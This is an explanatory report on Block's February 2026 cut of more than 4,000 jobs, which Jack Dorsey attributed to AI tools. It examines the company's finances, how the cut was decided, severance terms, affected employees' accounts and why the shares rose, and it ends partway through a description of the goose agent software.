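# Block's February 2026 job cuts and the dispute over AI's part in them

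## What was Block before the cuts?

Block, Inc. is an American financial technology company. It owns Square, which small businesses use to take card payments, Cash App, which people use to send, spend and borrow money, and Afterpay, which lets shoppers pay in instalments. On 26 February 2026 it announced that it would cut more than 4,000 jobs from a workforce of just over 10,000. Jack Dorsey, its co-founder and chief executive, gave AI tools as the reason. Any assessment of his explanation needs to consider that Block's workforce had already been shrinking for two years while its business grew.

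### What the company does

Square is Block's oldest business. It started in February 2009, when many small businesses had no practical way to take cards, and has since added ordering and stock software, online shops, payroll, staff rotas, bank accounts and loans. According to Block's *Form 10-K* for 2025, its annual report to the US securities regulator, more than 4.5 million sellers put $250 billion of sales through Square that year. Square takes a fee on each payment and pays the card networks and processors out of it. It also charges for software and lends to sellers, who repay through a fixed percentage of every card sale.

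Cash App had 59 million monthly users in the United States in December 2025. Sending money to a friend from a linked debit account is free, and Block regards this as marketing, since a payment to someone without the app may recruit a new customer. Block earns from what people do with the money afterwards. If they spend it with the Cash App debit card, Block collects a share of the fee the shop pays. If they want it in their bank account at once, instead of in one to three days, they pay a fee. They can also buy bitcoin, or take a short loan for a fixed fee through Cash App Borrow.

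Borrow has driven much of the recent growth. In *Our Financial Outlook*, Block's finance chief, Amrita Ahuja (2025), told investors that a $100 loan brings in $5 of gross profit, of which $3 goes on recurring costs, mainly bad debts and processing, leaving $2. Because the loan lasts only about 21 days, Block can lend the same $100 about 17 times a year and earn roughly a third of that amount.

Afterpay, which Block bought in early 2022, lets shoppers split a purchase into three or four payments, usually two weeks apart, with no fee if they pay on time. Block pays the shop immediately, keeps a percentage, and bears the loss if the shopper never pays. The company counts Afterpay's results as part of Cash App.

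Block's businesses outside Square and Cash App are small. It owns most of the music streaming service TIDAL. It also makes Bitkey, a device and app that let people hold their own bitcoin, and Proto, a line of bitcoin-mining machines first sold in the third quarter of 2025. In that quarter, everything outside Square and Cash App contributed $20 million of Block's $2.66 billion gross profit. Cash App contributed about 61% and Square about 38%.

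### How Block measures itself

Bitcoin sales make revenue a poor guide to Block's size. When a Cash App customer buys $100 of bitcoin, Block books the full $100 as revenue, although it spends nearly all of that on the coin. Block's *Q3 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2025) reports $1.97 billion of bitcoin revenue for the quarter, almost a third of total revenue, and $1.89 billion of bitcoin costs. The $72 million left over was less than 3% of gross profit. Customers had also bought less bitcoin by value than a year earlier, so total revenue rose by only 2% while gross profit rose by 18%.

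Block measures its size and growth by gross profit, which is revenue minus the direct costs of providing the service. This makes a fast-growing lender look a little better than it is, because Block includes loan fees in gross profit but counts loans that go bad as operating expenses. Losses on payments, loans and instalment purchases were $363 million in the third quarter of 2025, up 89% from a year earlier, so part of the growth in gross profit came with losses that the figure leaves out.

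That bill does reduce adjusted operating income, Block's preferred measure of profit. Ordinary operating income is gross profit minus the costs of running the company, such as wages, marketing, administration and bad loans. To get the adjusted figure, Block adds back costs it considers unrepresentative, including write-downs, the gradual writing-off of assets from acquisitions, some legal and regulatory charges, and restructuring charges. A restructuring charge is the one-off cost of a job cut, mostly severance, notice pay, benefits and shares that vest early. Block does not add back ordinary pay in shares, so the measure is stricter than some that technology companies use.

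In the last quarter of 2024, Block's operating income was $13 million, but its adjusted operating income was $402 million. Legal, restructuring and similar charges, mostly for litigation and regulatory matters, accounted for $203 million of the difference, and write-downs accounted for another $134 million. When a company lays people off, adjusted operating income excludes the severance but includes the savings in wages as soon as the employees leave the payroll.

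Block's main target is its version of the "Rule of 40", which investors in software companies often use. Under the rule, a company's growth rate and profit margin should add up to at least 40. Block adds the yearly growth of its gross profit to its adjusted operating income as a percentage of gross profit. For 2024, the company reported in the shareholder letter attached to its *Form 8-K* (2025) that both numbers were about 18% and the score was 36.5. Dorsey had promised to reach 40 in 2026.

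The rule counts a point of growth and a point of margin equally, but margin is easier for a company to raise by its own decisions. At the size Block expected to be in 2026, cutting costs by about $120 million a year would add one point of margin.

### Fewer staff from 2023 on

In its annual report for 2023, Block (2024) counted 12,985 full-time employees, its peak. Dorsey already thought this too many. He had taken direct charge of Square that autumn after its chief executive, Alyssa Henry, left. *Jack Dorsey’s Block plans more layoffs just days after cuts at Tidal* (Hays, 2024) quotes him as writing to staff that the growth of the company had "far outpaced the growth of our business and revenue". The argument that Block had simply hired too many people began with that remark.

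In November 2023 Block announced what it called an absolute cap of 12,000 employees. It planned to get below the cap by managing performance more strictly, centralising teams that duplicated each other's work, and doing fewer things. The cap would stay until the business had clearly grown faster than the company. Block ended the year 985 people over the cap, and in January 2024 it cut about 1,000 jobs.

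The larger change of 2024 was to Block's structure. Square and Cash App had run largely as separate companies under one owner, each with its own staff for the same kinds of work. Block moved to what it calls a functional organisation, which groups people by discipline. Engineers, for instance, belong to one engineering organisation whichever product they work on. Dorsey told shareholders in February 2025 that this would speed up product delivery and tie Square and Cash App more closely together. It also removed a reason for keeping many duplicate teams.

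During another round of cuts, one anonymous employee told Hays that Dorsey "thinks he can operate a 12,000 person company like a start up" and called the outcome "pure chaos". In the autumn of 2024 Block laid off scores of people at TIDAL, including everyone in product management and product marketing, and then wound down TBD, a unit that built tools for decentralised finance.

A further 931 people lost their jobs in March 2025, according to *Jack Dorsey's Block looking to cut up to 10% of workforce* (2026) from The Block, a news site with no connection to the company. The cap cannot explain that round. Morningstar's *Block Inc*, a company profile from the spring of 2025, lists 11,372 employees, about 600 below the cap, which is most likely the count at the end of 2024. By the end of 2025 the number had fallen to 10,205.

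The table shows these counts beside gross profit, with the 2025 gross profit figure from Block's *Q4 2025 Prepared Remarks*. The last column divides gross profit by the number of employees, which excludes the contractors and temporary staff Block also uses.

| Year | Full-time employees at year end | Gross profit | Gross profit per employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 12,985 | $7.50 billion | $578,000 |
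| 2024 | 11,372 | $8.89 billion | $782,000 |
| 2025 | 10,205 | $10.36 billion | $1,015,000 |

Over two years, Block's staff shrank by 21% while its gross profit grew by 38%. The business had therefore grown faster than the workforce, which was the condition Block set in 2023 for hiring again.

It is hard to tell from the totals how much of this was efficiency, since a loan book can grow without many more people to run it. Block's management gave most of the credit to the reorganisation. At the company's Investor Day in November 2025, Ahuja said that the functional structure had been "a key driver" of a rise of more than $2 billion in yearly adjusted operating income since 2022 (*Block Investor Day 2025 Transcriptions*). She named automation as one of several areas where Block could save more in future.

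### The position in early February 2026

At its first Investor Day in three years, Block set the targets investors would measure it against. For 2026, Ahuja forecast gross profit of $11.98 billion, up 17%, and adjusted operating income of $2.70 billion, up 31%. Those forecasts gave a Rule of 40 score of about 39.5, slightly below the 40 Block had promised, and she said the company would try to beat them. The 2028 targets were $15.8 billion in gross profit and $4.6 billion in adjusted operating income.

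Profit was therefore to grow about twice as fast as gross profit, so costs had to grow more slowly than gross profit. Ahuja projected that product development, which includes the engineers and was Block's largest operating expense, would take a falling share of gross profit, as would administration. Marketing would hold its share, and loan losses would take a larger one.

None of this obviously required a mass layoff. Block's 2026 forecasts left room for costs to rise by about $1.1 billion from 2025. Three months after publishing them, Block cut two fifths of its staff, so either its plans had changed or it had not disclosed all of them.

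Investors had been losing patience. Late in 2024 the shares stood about 70% below their 2021 high. They fell more than 30% in 2025 ahead of Investor Day, while the main stock indexes rose, and Block had missed analysts' revenue forecasts six quarters in a row, according to TSG's *Block’s Stock Pops 9% on Gross Profit Forecast, 3-year Financial Outlook* (2025). Bitcoin distorts revenue, so some of those misses may mean little. But in the third quarter of 2025 Block also missed forecasts for adjusted earnings per share, reporting 54 cents against an expected 63, and the shares dropped nearly 10% in after-hours trading.

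Ahuja said at the Investor Day that the shares were trading far below their real value, and announced that Block would authorize another $5 billion in share buybacks. The price rose 9% that day, but the gain did not last. On Friday 6 February 2026 the shares closed at $55.97, which The Block put at roughly 37% lower than a year earlier and 13% lower than at the start of January.

The next day, Bloomberg published *Dorsey's Block cutting up to 10% of staff in efficiency push* (Mascarenhas and Mason, 2026). It reported that Block was telling hundreds of employees during their annual performance reviews that they might lose their jobs. Unnamed people familiar with the matter said up to 10% of the workforce was at risk. Block did not immediately respond to the reporters.

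Ten per cent would have been about 1,000 people, roughly as many as in January 2024 and March 2025. Mascarenhas and Mason linked the cuts to the overhaul under way since 2024. They mentioned AI only in connection with goose, Block's in-house AI software, which they listed alongside the bitcoin-mining business as something the company was trying to grow. Managers expected to finish the reviews in late February, and Block was due to publish its fourth-quarter results on the 26th.

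## What did Block announce on 26 February 2026?

On Thursday 26 February, Block published its results for the last quarter of 2025 and announced job cuts about four times as large as those Mascarenhas and Mason had reported nineteen days earlier. It explained the decision in three documents. Dorsey emailed staff a note, which he also posted on X and, as @jack, on the smaller social network Nostr. He wrote to investors in the opening two pages of Block's *Q4 2025 Shareholder Letter*. Block's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) gives the legal and financial details. American companies use this form to disclose important events between their regular reports.

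Block's explanation varied somewhat by audience. Dorsey told staff that AI tools, "paired with smaller and flatter teams", had made a new way of working possible. With shareholders, he emphasised the tools almost exclusively. In the body of the 8-K, Block said the plan was intended to "better align our organizational structure with our operating model and strategic priorities". It mentioned AI there only among the risks, warning that the benefits it expected from AI tools might not materialise.

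Little can be inferred from this wording, because companies use it for almost any restructuring and Block attached the shareholder letter to the form. Block "furnished" the letter instead of "filing" it, which is normal for quarterly results. One section of US securities law makes companies liable for misleading statements only in documents they file, so Dorsey's claims about AI carried a little less legal exposure than the filed figures for the cost of the cut. The general ban on securities fraud covers both.

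### The argument in the shareholder letter

Dorsey began by reporting that yearly growth in gross profit had risen from 9% in the first quarter of 2025 to 24% in the fourth, when Block's Rule of 40 score reached 44. He wrote that these results were only beginning to reflect faster product development, and he stood by the targets from Investor Day. He then asked why the company should change how it worked.

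Lending seems to have contributed more to growth than product development did, judging by the figures in the same letter. Gross profit in the fourth quarter was $561 million higher than a year earlier, and $384 million of the increase came from Financial Solutions, the category that includes Cash App Borrow. The amount lent through Borrow had more than tripled as Block offered loans to more people. Growth from lending is weak evidence about how many employees the company needs.

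Dorsey answered his own question by writing that "intelligence tools", his name for the AI systems Block builds and uses, "have changed what it means to build and run a company". He wrote that Block could already see internally that a much smaller team using the tools could do more work and do it better, and that the tools were improving faster every week. He thought most companies were late to realise this, and predicted that the majority would make similar changes within a year. He said he would rather make the changes "honestly and on our own terms" than wait until he had no choice.

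Those two pages contain no measurements of what the tools had done. Dorsey gave no example of a team that had shrunk and kept up its output, or a job that now took half the time. He also didn't adequately explain why higher productivity should lead to job cuts. If each employee can produce more, a company with plenty left to build could keep everyone and build it sooner. The closest he came to addressing this was to say he believed a smaller company is faster.

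He then set out how Block would operate. "Intelligence" would be at the core of the company, by which he meant that AI would help make decisions, manage risk, develop products and serve customers. Customers would eventually be able to build their own features on top of Block's. The company would also narrow its work to four things:

- capabilities for customers
- the interfaces that deliver those capabilities
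- AI that offers customers guidance before they ask for it
- an AI model that coordinates Block's own operations

Finally, he wanted speed. A company of Block's new size, he wrote, "has no excuse for being slow".

Dorsey wrote that efficiency was only part of the reason. He said AI would also have economic effects on the small businesses and individuals who use Square and Cash App, and that Block had to help them through it. He did not say how cutting two fifths of the staff would affect that help.

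### How large the cut was

Press reports described the cut as "nearly half", "40%" or "more than 4,000" jobs. All of these refer to the same fall, from just over 10,000 people to just under 6,000. Block had 10,205 full-time employees at the end of 2025, so the cut comes to at least 4,200 people, or a little over 41%. Dorsey used "nearly half" with both staff and shareholders, but the "more than 40%" in the 8-K is closer.

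The total includes people outside the United States who were only "entering consultation" and had not yet lost their jobs. It may also overlap with the dismissals Block was already making through performance reviews. Ivan Ureña-Valdes, a data analyst who lost his job on the 26th, told Business Insider that those dismissals had largely finished by then (newscontroller, *I'm a data analyst who survived 3 rounds of layoffs at Block*, 2026, a blog's repost of the interview). If hundreds of people had already left, Block should have had fewer than 10,000 employees by late February, unless it had also been hiring. Its starting figure may therefore count some people who lost their jobs in the reviews.

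Dorsey also set a target of at least $2 million in gross profit per employee, according to the news magazine of the Australian Computer Society (ACS). That was about double the 2025 figure of about $1 million. Block would reach the target by carrying out the cut and meeting its own forecast, since it now forecast $12.20 billion of gross profit for 2026, or slightly more than $2 million for each of just under 6,000 employees.

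### How Block chose the number

Dorsey's later account suggests that Block's plans changed after it published its November forecasts. Burleigh (2026), in *Twitter cofounder Jack Dorsey breaks down his thought process*, drew on a podcast Dorsey recorded with Sequoia Capital, an investment firm with a partner on Block's board. Dorsey said he and other leaders had experimented with new AI models over the December holidays, found them much more powerful than earlier ones, and agreed on their return that the company could not stay the same size. They went from exploring the idea to carrying it out within three weeks. He wrote the board a detailed note, and the directors were receptive.

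Block's leaders worked out the size of the new company by asking how few people it needed. They first asked how many it needed to keep its services running without interruption, then how many to comply fully with its regulators, and last how many to deliver the growth it had promised investors and rebuild the company around AI.

Amrita Ahuja, the finance chief, described much the same criteria to Fortune (2026). She said that there was no percentage target from the top, and that leaders across the company had built their plans from the ground up. They had to protect the reliability of Block's platforms, keep enough people for compliance and risk, and preserve the ability to build planned products. This fits Dorsey's version if 40% was the result of the exercise and not its starting point. Ureña-Valdes concluded from the secrecy that the decisions must have come from "very high up", since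 more than 4,000 people lost their jobs without anyone knowing beforehand. Both could be right, because a small group of senior people can build a plan from the ground up without telling other staff.

Only the last of Dorsey's questions mentions AI. Any company that thought it was overstaffed could ask how few people it needed to keep its services running and its regulators satisfied. The answers would depend on AI only where the tools had taken over people's work, and Dorsey did not say how much of the 40% that accounted for.

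Three weeks is also a short time for a regulated financial company to decide which 4,000 people to cut. In the note to staff, Dorsey said that Block had tested its choices "from multiple angles", but that some were probably wrong and the plan had room for corrections. On the podcast, he confirmed that the leaders had made some mistakes and had kept some extra positions in case that happened.

### Why one cut and not several

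Dorsey told staff that he could either shrink the company gradually, over months or years, as AI changed the work, or "be honest about where we are and act on it now". He chose the second because repeated rounds of cuts damage morale, focus, and customers' and shareholders' trust in a company's leaders.

Block's employees had already been through two years of repeated job cuts. Ureña-Valdes had survived three rounds before losing his job in this one. A single cut might understandably seem kinder than several more rounds.

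Dorsey added on the podcast that he did not want to make the cut later "with our backs against a wall", and that acting while the business was healthy allowed Block to be more generous to the people leaving and to those staying. The severance terms give this some support, since a company short of cash would have struggled to offer them.

Gradual cuts have an advantage that Dorsey did not discuss in his note. Managers can check whether the tools really do the work before more people leave, and stop if they do not. Block made the February cuts all at once, so it would learn only afterwards whether it had been right. The single cut also did not prevent further rounds, as Block cut more jobs in November 2026.

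### What the cut would cost

Block told the regulator that it expected a restructuring charge of $450 million to $500 million. Most of that would be cash, and the rest would be the accounting cost of employees' shares vesting, or becoming theirs to keep. Block expected to record most of the charge in the first quarter of 2026 and to substantially complete the plan by the end of June.

The charge comes to between $107,000 and $119,000 for each of about 4,200 people. It was more than a quarter of Block's 2025 operating income of $1.71 billion, but Block would exclude all of it from adjusted operating income.

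Dorsey put the severance terms near the top of his note, before his reasons. Employees in the United States would receive:

- 20 weeks' salary, plus one week for each year they had worked at Block
- the shares due to vest by the end of May
- six months of health care
- their work devices
- $5,000 to spend on whatever they needed for the transition

Someone with four years at the company would therefore get 24 weeks' pay. Ureña-Valdes, the only earner in his family, called the package generous and said it made a rough situation a little easier.

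Dorsey wrote that employees elsewhere would get similar support, with details that depended on local rules. Many countries require an employer to consult employees or their representatives before making a large number of people redundant. In those countries, Block could propose to remove a job on 26 February but could not simply dismiss the person that day, which is why Dorsey wrote of people "being asked to leave or entering into consultation".

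### Where the jobs went

Outsiders could learn very little about which teams and countries had lost people. Kurtenbach (2026) reported for the Associated Press the next morning, in *Jack Dorsey lays off 40% of Block*, that it was unclear who would lose their jobs and where. Block refused to give Ireland's public broadcaster, RTÉ, a regional breakdown, according to RTÉ's *Irish impact of Block layoffs not clear*.

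Block had about 300 employees in Ireland and had announced new Dublin offices the month before. A cut in proportion to the worldwide one would have meant losing about 120 of those jobs. Employers in Ireland must notify the government if they plan 30 or more redundancies, and the Department of Enterprise told RTÉ that it had received no such notice from Block. That does not rule out job cuts there, because consultation was only just beginning in several countries.

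Block had more than 1,000 staff in Australia, the home of Afterpay. Joel Moran, an Afterpay marketing vice-president, wrote on LinkedIn that he had lost his job and that it "feels scary right now". Block did not answer when ACS asked how many others in Australia would lose their jobs. Citing the trade publication Mumbrella, People Matters' *Block cuts dozens of marketing roles in Australia after global layoffs* reports that nearly two dozen people lost marketing and communications jobs across Afterpay, Square and the corporate teams. The same article reports that about 60% of Block's full-time Australian jobs disappeared. That would be some 600 people, which seems inconsistent with an article about two dozen losses, so the percentage may describe only the marketing teams.

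The federal WARN Act generally requires larger US employers to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff, and many states publish the notices. WARNTracker's *47 WARN Layoff Notices for Block from Jan 2024 to Apr 2026* lists only two dated 26 February 2026. One covers 83 people in Arizona and the other 61 remote employees in Colorado, whose jobs were to end on 28 April. A second collection, US WARN layoff notices' *Block*, lists the same two and no others for the year.

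Together they account for 144 people, or about 3% of the cut. The equivalent notices for March 2025 covered roughly 400 of the 931 people who lost their jobs in that round, including 240 in California. The 2026 cut was more than four times as large and probably included jobs in California, where Block has its main address. The law counts job losses mostly by site, and many Block employees work remotely, so the company may not have had to file everywhere. The two collections could also be missing some notices. In either case, the notices don't show how the cut was distributed.

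Individual accounts show that the cut reached well beyond routine office work. Block laid off data analysts and marketers, but also people who built AI systems. Tangermann's *A Machine Learning Engineer Thought He Was Safe From AI Layoffs* describes one of them, who told Business Insider that the layoff had blindsided him.

### How staff found out

Ureña-Valdes was interviewing a candidate for a job at Block when Dorsey's email arrived. A colleague messaged to ask if he was okay, and he guessed that he had been laid off. He had to tell the candidate that he had just lost his own job and might not be able to submit his feedback. He said that in earlier rounds people had lost access to the company's systems almost at once, so it was odd to still be on the call.

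Dorsey deliberately let the departing employees keep using email and Slack, the company's chat service, until Thursday evening so they could say goodbye. He wrote that he did not want people to vanish from both as if they had never worked there. "i'd rather it feel awkward and human than efficient and cold," he wrote. The announcement came that same Thursday, so they had only a few hours.

Ureña-Valdes did not dispute the reason Dorsey gave. Much of his work was finding the right data, writing a query to extract it and producing a report, and AI had made each step much faster. He had expected AI to lead to job losses eventually, but not this soon, and he thought it fairer of Dorsey to say so openly. But he was also working on two projects, probably his largest since joining Block. His account is good evidence that AI had sped up an analyst's tasks, but it does not establish that Block no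 longer needed the analyst.

Debbie O'Brien had joined Block only weeks earlier, after being laid off by Microsoft. She worked from Mallorca, Spain, helping software developers use AI agents, which are AI models that carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction. Her work centered on goose, Block's open-source software for running these agents. *She joined Block to build AI. Weeks later, AI cost her job* (Estrada, 2026) retells her story from a video she posted the next day.

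O'Brien, who was in Spain, was in a training session when a manager abruptly ended the call and told everyone to check their email. Colleagues began writing on Slack that they had lost their jobs. She could find only Dorsey's general note, which said nothing about her own position, and spent hours not knowing whether she still had a job. Dorsey had promised that everyone would hear that day, but it was already around half past midnight in Spain when she opened her computer again and found termination papers to sign. She said that at least she could sleep then, because she knew.

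She avoided blaming Dorsey or her managers, and compared the decision to flipping a light switch. She advised others in the industry to cut fixed costs such as housing and prepare for more layoffs. Her case fits poorly with any simple account in which AI replaced the people it made unnecessary. Block had hired her only a few weeks earlier to spread the tools that Dorsey said had changed the company, so it had either misjudged its needs then or quickly changed its mind about them.

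Block had scheduled its investor call for 2 p.m. Pacific time and a video meeting, in which Dorsey would thank the staff, for 3:35 p.m. Zamost, a former employee, wrote in the essay *I Worked for Block. Its AI Job Cuts Aren’t What They Seem* that employees filled the screen with thumbs-down emojis. Dorsey wore a hat with the word "LOVE" on it, which angered at least one person there, Futurism reported.

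The cuts affected some employees long after they left. Sneh Hira, who had joined Afterpay in 2022, said she understood the cut was a business decision but still felt "rejected and, honestly, hurt". In her account of the job search that followed, retold in Tech Times UK's *Laid-Off Block Worker Compares Job Hunt to Dating Apps* (2026), she sometimes spent hours preparing, met several people at a company and got good feedback, then never heard from it again.

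## Why did Block's shares jump?

Block's shares closed at $54.53 in New York on Thursday 26 February, before the company announced the job cuts, and at $63.70 on Friday, up 16.8%. Block also raised its profit forecast when it announced the cuts, and losing two fifths of the staff would have pushed that forecast up whatever the reason for the cuts. The rise in the share price therefore does not by itself show that investors agreed with Dorsey about AI.

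### How far the shares rose

The shares had gained 5% on Thursday before the news came out. According to the Associated Press report that Fortune (2026) carried, they reached nearly $69 in after-hours trading, which is about 26% above the close. Saini and Basil, writing for Reuters, put the rise at 25%, and SiliconANGLE's *Block rallies after Dorsey slashes 40% of workforce in AI-native reset* (2026) put it at more than 23%. Each figure reflects a single moment while the price was moving, and relatively few shares change hands after hours.

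The gain had shrunk to 18% before the New York market opened on Friday, according to InvestmentNews' *Block shares surge after mass AI-fuelled layoffs*. The shares closed at $63.70, having lost more than a third of their after-hours gain (Ballesteros, 2026, *Block Inc. (XYZ) Skyrockets 16.8% as Firm Lets Go of 4K Employees*). Some reports quote prices near $96, but these appear to be in Australian dollars, from Block's second listing in Sydney.

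The rise added roughly $5.6 billion to Block's market value. That estimate assumes about 615 million shares, based on the total and per-share profit for the third quarter of 2026 reported in dpa-AFX's *Block Inc. Q3 Profit Rises* (2026). The number of shares in February was probably slightly different.

### What else Block told investors

Block's fourth-quarter gross profit grew 24% to $2.87 billion, beating the company's own forecast. But the results were close to what analysts expected. SiliconANGLE reported adjusted earnings of 65 cents a share, against an expected 64, and revenue of $6.25 billion, against an expected $6.29 billion. Beating earnings expectations by one cent would not normally move a share price by 17%.

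The new forecasts for 2026 were a much bigger surprise. The table compares them with those Block published three months earlier, using the figures in Block's prepared remarks for the investor call. The 2025 profit is calculated from the growth rate Block gave, and the cost line is gross profit minus adjusted operating income.

| | 2025 result | 2026 forecast in November 2025 | 2026 forecast in February 2026 |
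|---|---|---|---|
| Gross profit | $10.36 billion | $11.98 billion | $12.20 billion |
| Operating costs, as adjusted | $8.28 billion | $9.28 billion | $9.00 billion |
| Adjusted operating income | $2.08 billion | $2.70 billion | $3.20 billion |
| Adjusted operating income as a share of gross profit | 20% | 23% | 26% |

Block now expected adjusted operating income to grow by 54% in 2026 instead of 31%. That forecast went up by $500 million, but the gross profit forecast went up by only $220 million. Even if every extra dollar of gross profit became operating income, the remaining $280 million had to come from lower costs.

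To see how a smaller wage bill does this, suppose each departing employee had cost Block $200,000 a year in pay, shares and benefits (an illustrative round number, not a company figure). Cutting 4,200 jobs would save $840 million in a full year, or $420 million in 2026 if the savings ran for half of it. Severance would not reduce the gain, because the adjusted figure excludes it.

The job cuts raise Block's profit by the same amount whether AI tools took over the work or Block never needed the people. For a while, this is true even if the work still needs doing and nobody is left to do it, because lost customers and broken software take time to show up in the accounts.

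Block's costs were still going to rise by about $700 million from 2025, even though it was cutting two fifths of its staff, because it planned to spend more on marketing and expected larger loan losses as Cash App Borrow grew. Ahuja told investors to expect only a modest benefit from the cuts in the first quarter and the full effect in the second half, when Block would earn just under 60% of the year's adjusted operating income. Investors could therefore expect a full year of savings only in 2027.

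### How much of the jump was about AI?

Block's forecast for adjusted operating income rose by 18.5%, and its shares rose by 16.8%. An investor who valued the company at the same multiple of forecast profit as before would have reached roughly Friday's price without considering AI. The match may be partly luck, since share prices depend on many years of profit, not just the next. Still, the higher forecast could explain the size of the jump without an extra premium for being an AI company.

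Investors' belief in AI could also have affected the share price through the forecast. It depended on Block continuing to grow with fewer than 6,000 people, which the company said AI would make possible. Ahuja told Fortune that AI had already made the workforce more productive, and that this helped support the decision to raise the forecast. But an investor who thought Block had been overstaffed for years could have found the forecast just as credible. Either belief was a reason to buy the shares, and the price does not show which one investors held.

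Journalists explained the rise in different ways. *Block CEO Jack Dorsey lays off nearly half of his staff* (Angelo, 2026) attributed it to investors betting on productivity gains from AI, while InvestmentNews emphasised wider margins and tighter cost control. Neither article offers evidence, such as a survey of buyers, favouring one explanation over the other.

Brett Horn, who covers Block for the research firm Morningstar, was more cautious than the market. In a note on the evening of the announcement, which Estrada quotes, he wrote that growth had accelerated meaningfully and that margins would improve materially under the new forecasts. But he called the long-term impact of "dramatically reducing staff and betting on AI productivity gains" uncertain, and he kept his fair value estimate at $83 a share.

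That estimate was 52% above Thursday's close, so Horn already thought the shares were cheap before the cut. He did not conclude that the cut made Block worth more. He wrote his note within hours of the news and may not yet have reworked his figures, but his doubt is reasonable. The savings were close to certain, but nobody could yet see how much losing 4,000 people's work and knowledge would hurt the company. Ahuja was also fairly careful about automation on the investor call, saying its long-term impact "will depend on thoughtful implementation at scale".

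She denied that the cut was a sudden reaction to market pressure and described it to Fortune as part of "a two-year journey". In January, the consultancy Oxford Economics had argued that blaming AI for job cuts "conveys a more positive message to investors" than admitting to weak demand or excessive hiring (Fortune, 2026). Block may have had this motive for citing AI, but that would not by itself explain why its shares rose, since investors can reward a cut without believing the reason given for it.

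### How investors treated other companies

If investors reliably rewarded companies for linking job cuts to AI, Block's jump would need little further explanation. They mostly have not.

*Goldman Sachs expects layoffs to keep rising* (Clifford, 2025) describes an analysis of recent layoffs that the bank's analysts did in late 2025. Investors used to welcome layoffs that were part of a strategic restructuring and sell the shares when the cause was falling sales. The analysts found that shares were now falling by an average of 2% even when companies gave a benign reason such as automation. They attributed this to investors not believing the companies. Investment spending, debt and interest costs had grown faster at the companies announcing layoffs than at others in their industries, and profits had grown more slowly, so these companies probably needed the savings.

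Block gave investors less cause for that suspicion. It announced its cut alongside accelerating gross profit, and it expected about $200 million of net interest expense in 2026 against $3.20 billion of adjusted operating income. The Goldman finding therefore fits Block's case better than it first appears, because investors were sceptical of companies that seemed to be cutting out of need, and Block could show that it was not short of money.

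In a larger 2026 study, Mark Ma of the University of Pittsburgh and his colleagues examined hundreds of announcements of AI investments and AI-linked layoffs by listed US companies over five years. Ma writes in Fortune's *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026) that the average share price reaction to the layoffs was close to zero, and that more than half of the reactions were negative or close to zero. He names Block as an exception.

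Ma takes the weak reaction as a sign that layoffs do hidden damage, mainly because employees who fear for their jobs turn against AI and work less productively with it. That is possible, but investors may also have expected many of the cuts, in which case the price would already have moved. Most layoffs are also far smaller than Block's relative to the company, and cutting 3% or 5% of staff does not raise a profit forecast by nearly a fifth. Still, the weak average reaction is evidence against the idea that mentioning AI is enough to lift a share price.

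The business channel CNBC tracked share prices for longer, at 23 companies that had tied layoffs to AI. It found that 13 were trading below their announcement-day price by 15 May 2026, according to Briefs' *Most S&P 500 Companies That Cut Jobs For AI Are Now Trading Lower* (2026). Those 13 had fallen by about 25% on average, with Salesforce down about 32% and Nike about 35%.

This evidence is weaker than it sounds. Thirteen out of 23 is about what coin tosses would give, and the 25% average leaves out the ten companies whose shares had not fallen. The comparison also starts on a different date for each company and, as Briefs presents it, does not adjust for market or industry movements over the same period, though shares such as Nike's can fall for many reasons unrelated to AI.

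Research on Chinese companies suggests that the first reaction may not last. *Talk, Walk, and Market Response* (2026) studies non-financial companies listed in mainland China from 2018 to mid-2025 and scores each for "AI washing", which here means exaggerating a company's AI activity in general, not blaming job cuts on AI. Shares of companies with high scores did unusually well just after the disclosure, then unusually badly six to twelve months later. Short-term investors bought in response to the exaggerated claims, while long-term institutions tended to recognise the exaggeration and sell.

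The result may not apply to Block, because China's stock market differs from New York's and Block is a financial company. But it suggests a way to test whether exaggerated claims about AI caused most of the February rise in Block's shares. If they did, one might expect the shares to lose that gain between late August 2026 and late February 2027.

### The shares since February

They had not done so by early November. Their rise was uneven, and good results did not always lift them. On 5 August Block reported second-quarter earnings well above analysts' forecasts and raised its outlook for the year again, yet the shares fell almost 2% in late trading, according to SiliconANGLE's *Block shares slip despite second-quarter beat and raised 2026 guidance* (2026). In the same results, however, net income fell to $89 million from $538 million a year earlier, partly because of legal and restructuring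 charges, and losses on payments and loans nearly doubled. Block also expected growth in gross profit to slow from 25% to 18% in the next quarter. A 2% fall in the share price is small enough that it may have had no particular cause.

Investors reacted much more strongly to the third-quarter results, which Block published after the market closed on 3 November. Adjusted earnings were $1.13 a share, against an expected $1.03. Block also gave its first forecast for 2027, predicting 30% growth in adjusted operating income, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Block (XYZ) Q3 2026* (2026). The shares rose about 6% that evening to $80.20, according to *Block-Aktie +6%: 92% Gewinnwachstum* (2026). By the close on 4 November they were up 15.3% at $87.63.

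Little of the jump came from the wider market. *Block Surges 16% on Earnings Beat and Raised Outlook* (Moadel, 2026) reports that the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, rose about 1.7% that day, while shares of PayPal and SoFi, two other financial technology companies, rose about 4%. Block therefore beat the index by more than 13 percentage points and the two rivals by about 11.

The November rise was nearly as large as February's, and it came without another announcement of thousands of job cuts. Strong results and a higher forecast seem to have been enough to move Block's shares that far, which makes it more plausible that the forecast also caused most of the February rise. The two events are not fully independent, because the lower wage bill was improving Block's results by November. The Slovak finance site SmartArena, which gives the closing price, also warns that the move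 cannot reliably be attributed to a single event.

Analysts still disagreed about what the company was worth. The brokerage Susquehanna raised its price target from $100 to $110 on 4 November and kept a "positive" rating (Wallace, *Block (NYSE:XYZ) Stock Price Target Raised at Susquehanna*, 2026). The investment bank Clear Street raised its target from $82 to $86 but advised clients only to hold the shares (AktienCheck, *Block Aktie*, 2026).

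On the afternoon of 5 November the shares were down 4.3% at $83.84. They were still 32% above their close on the day after the job cuts and 54% above their close on the day before that. Horn had valued them at $83 in February.

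## What could Block's AI tools do when the jobs were cut?

Block's new profit forecast depended on how much work the remaining employees could do with AI tools. By late February 2026, the company could cite a rise of more than 40% in the code each engineer shipped. That was a large gain for about half a year, but not enough on its own to make up for a 41% cut in jobs, and Block gave no comparable figure for the rest of its staff.

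### How goose works

The tool Block's leaders mentioned most often was goose, an open-source program that turns an AI model into an agent. A language model on its own takes in and produces text, so it can explain how to fix a bug but cannot open the file that contains it. Goose connects the model to software that can open the file.

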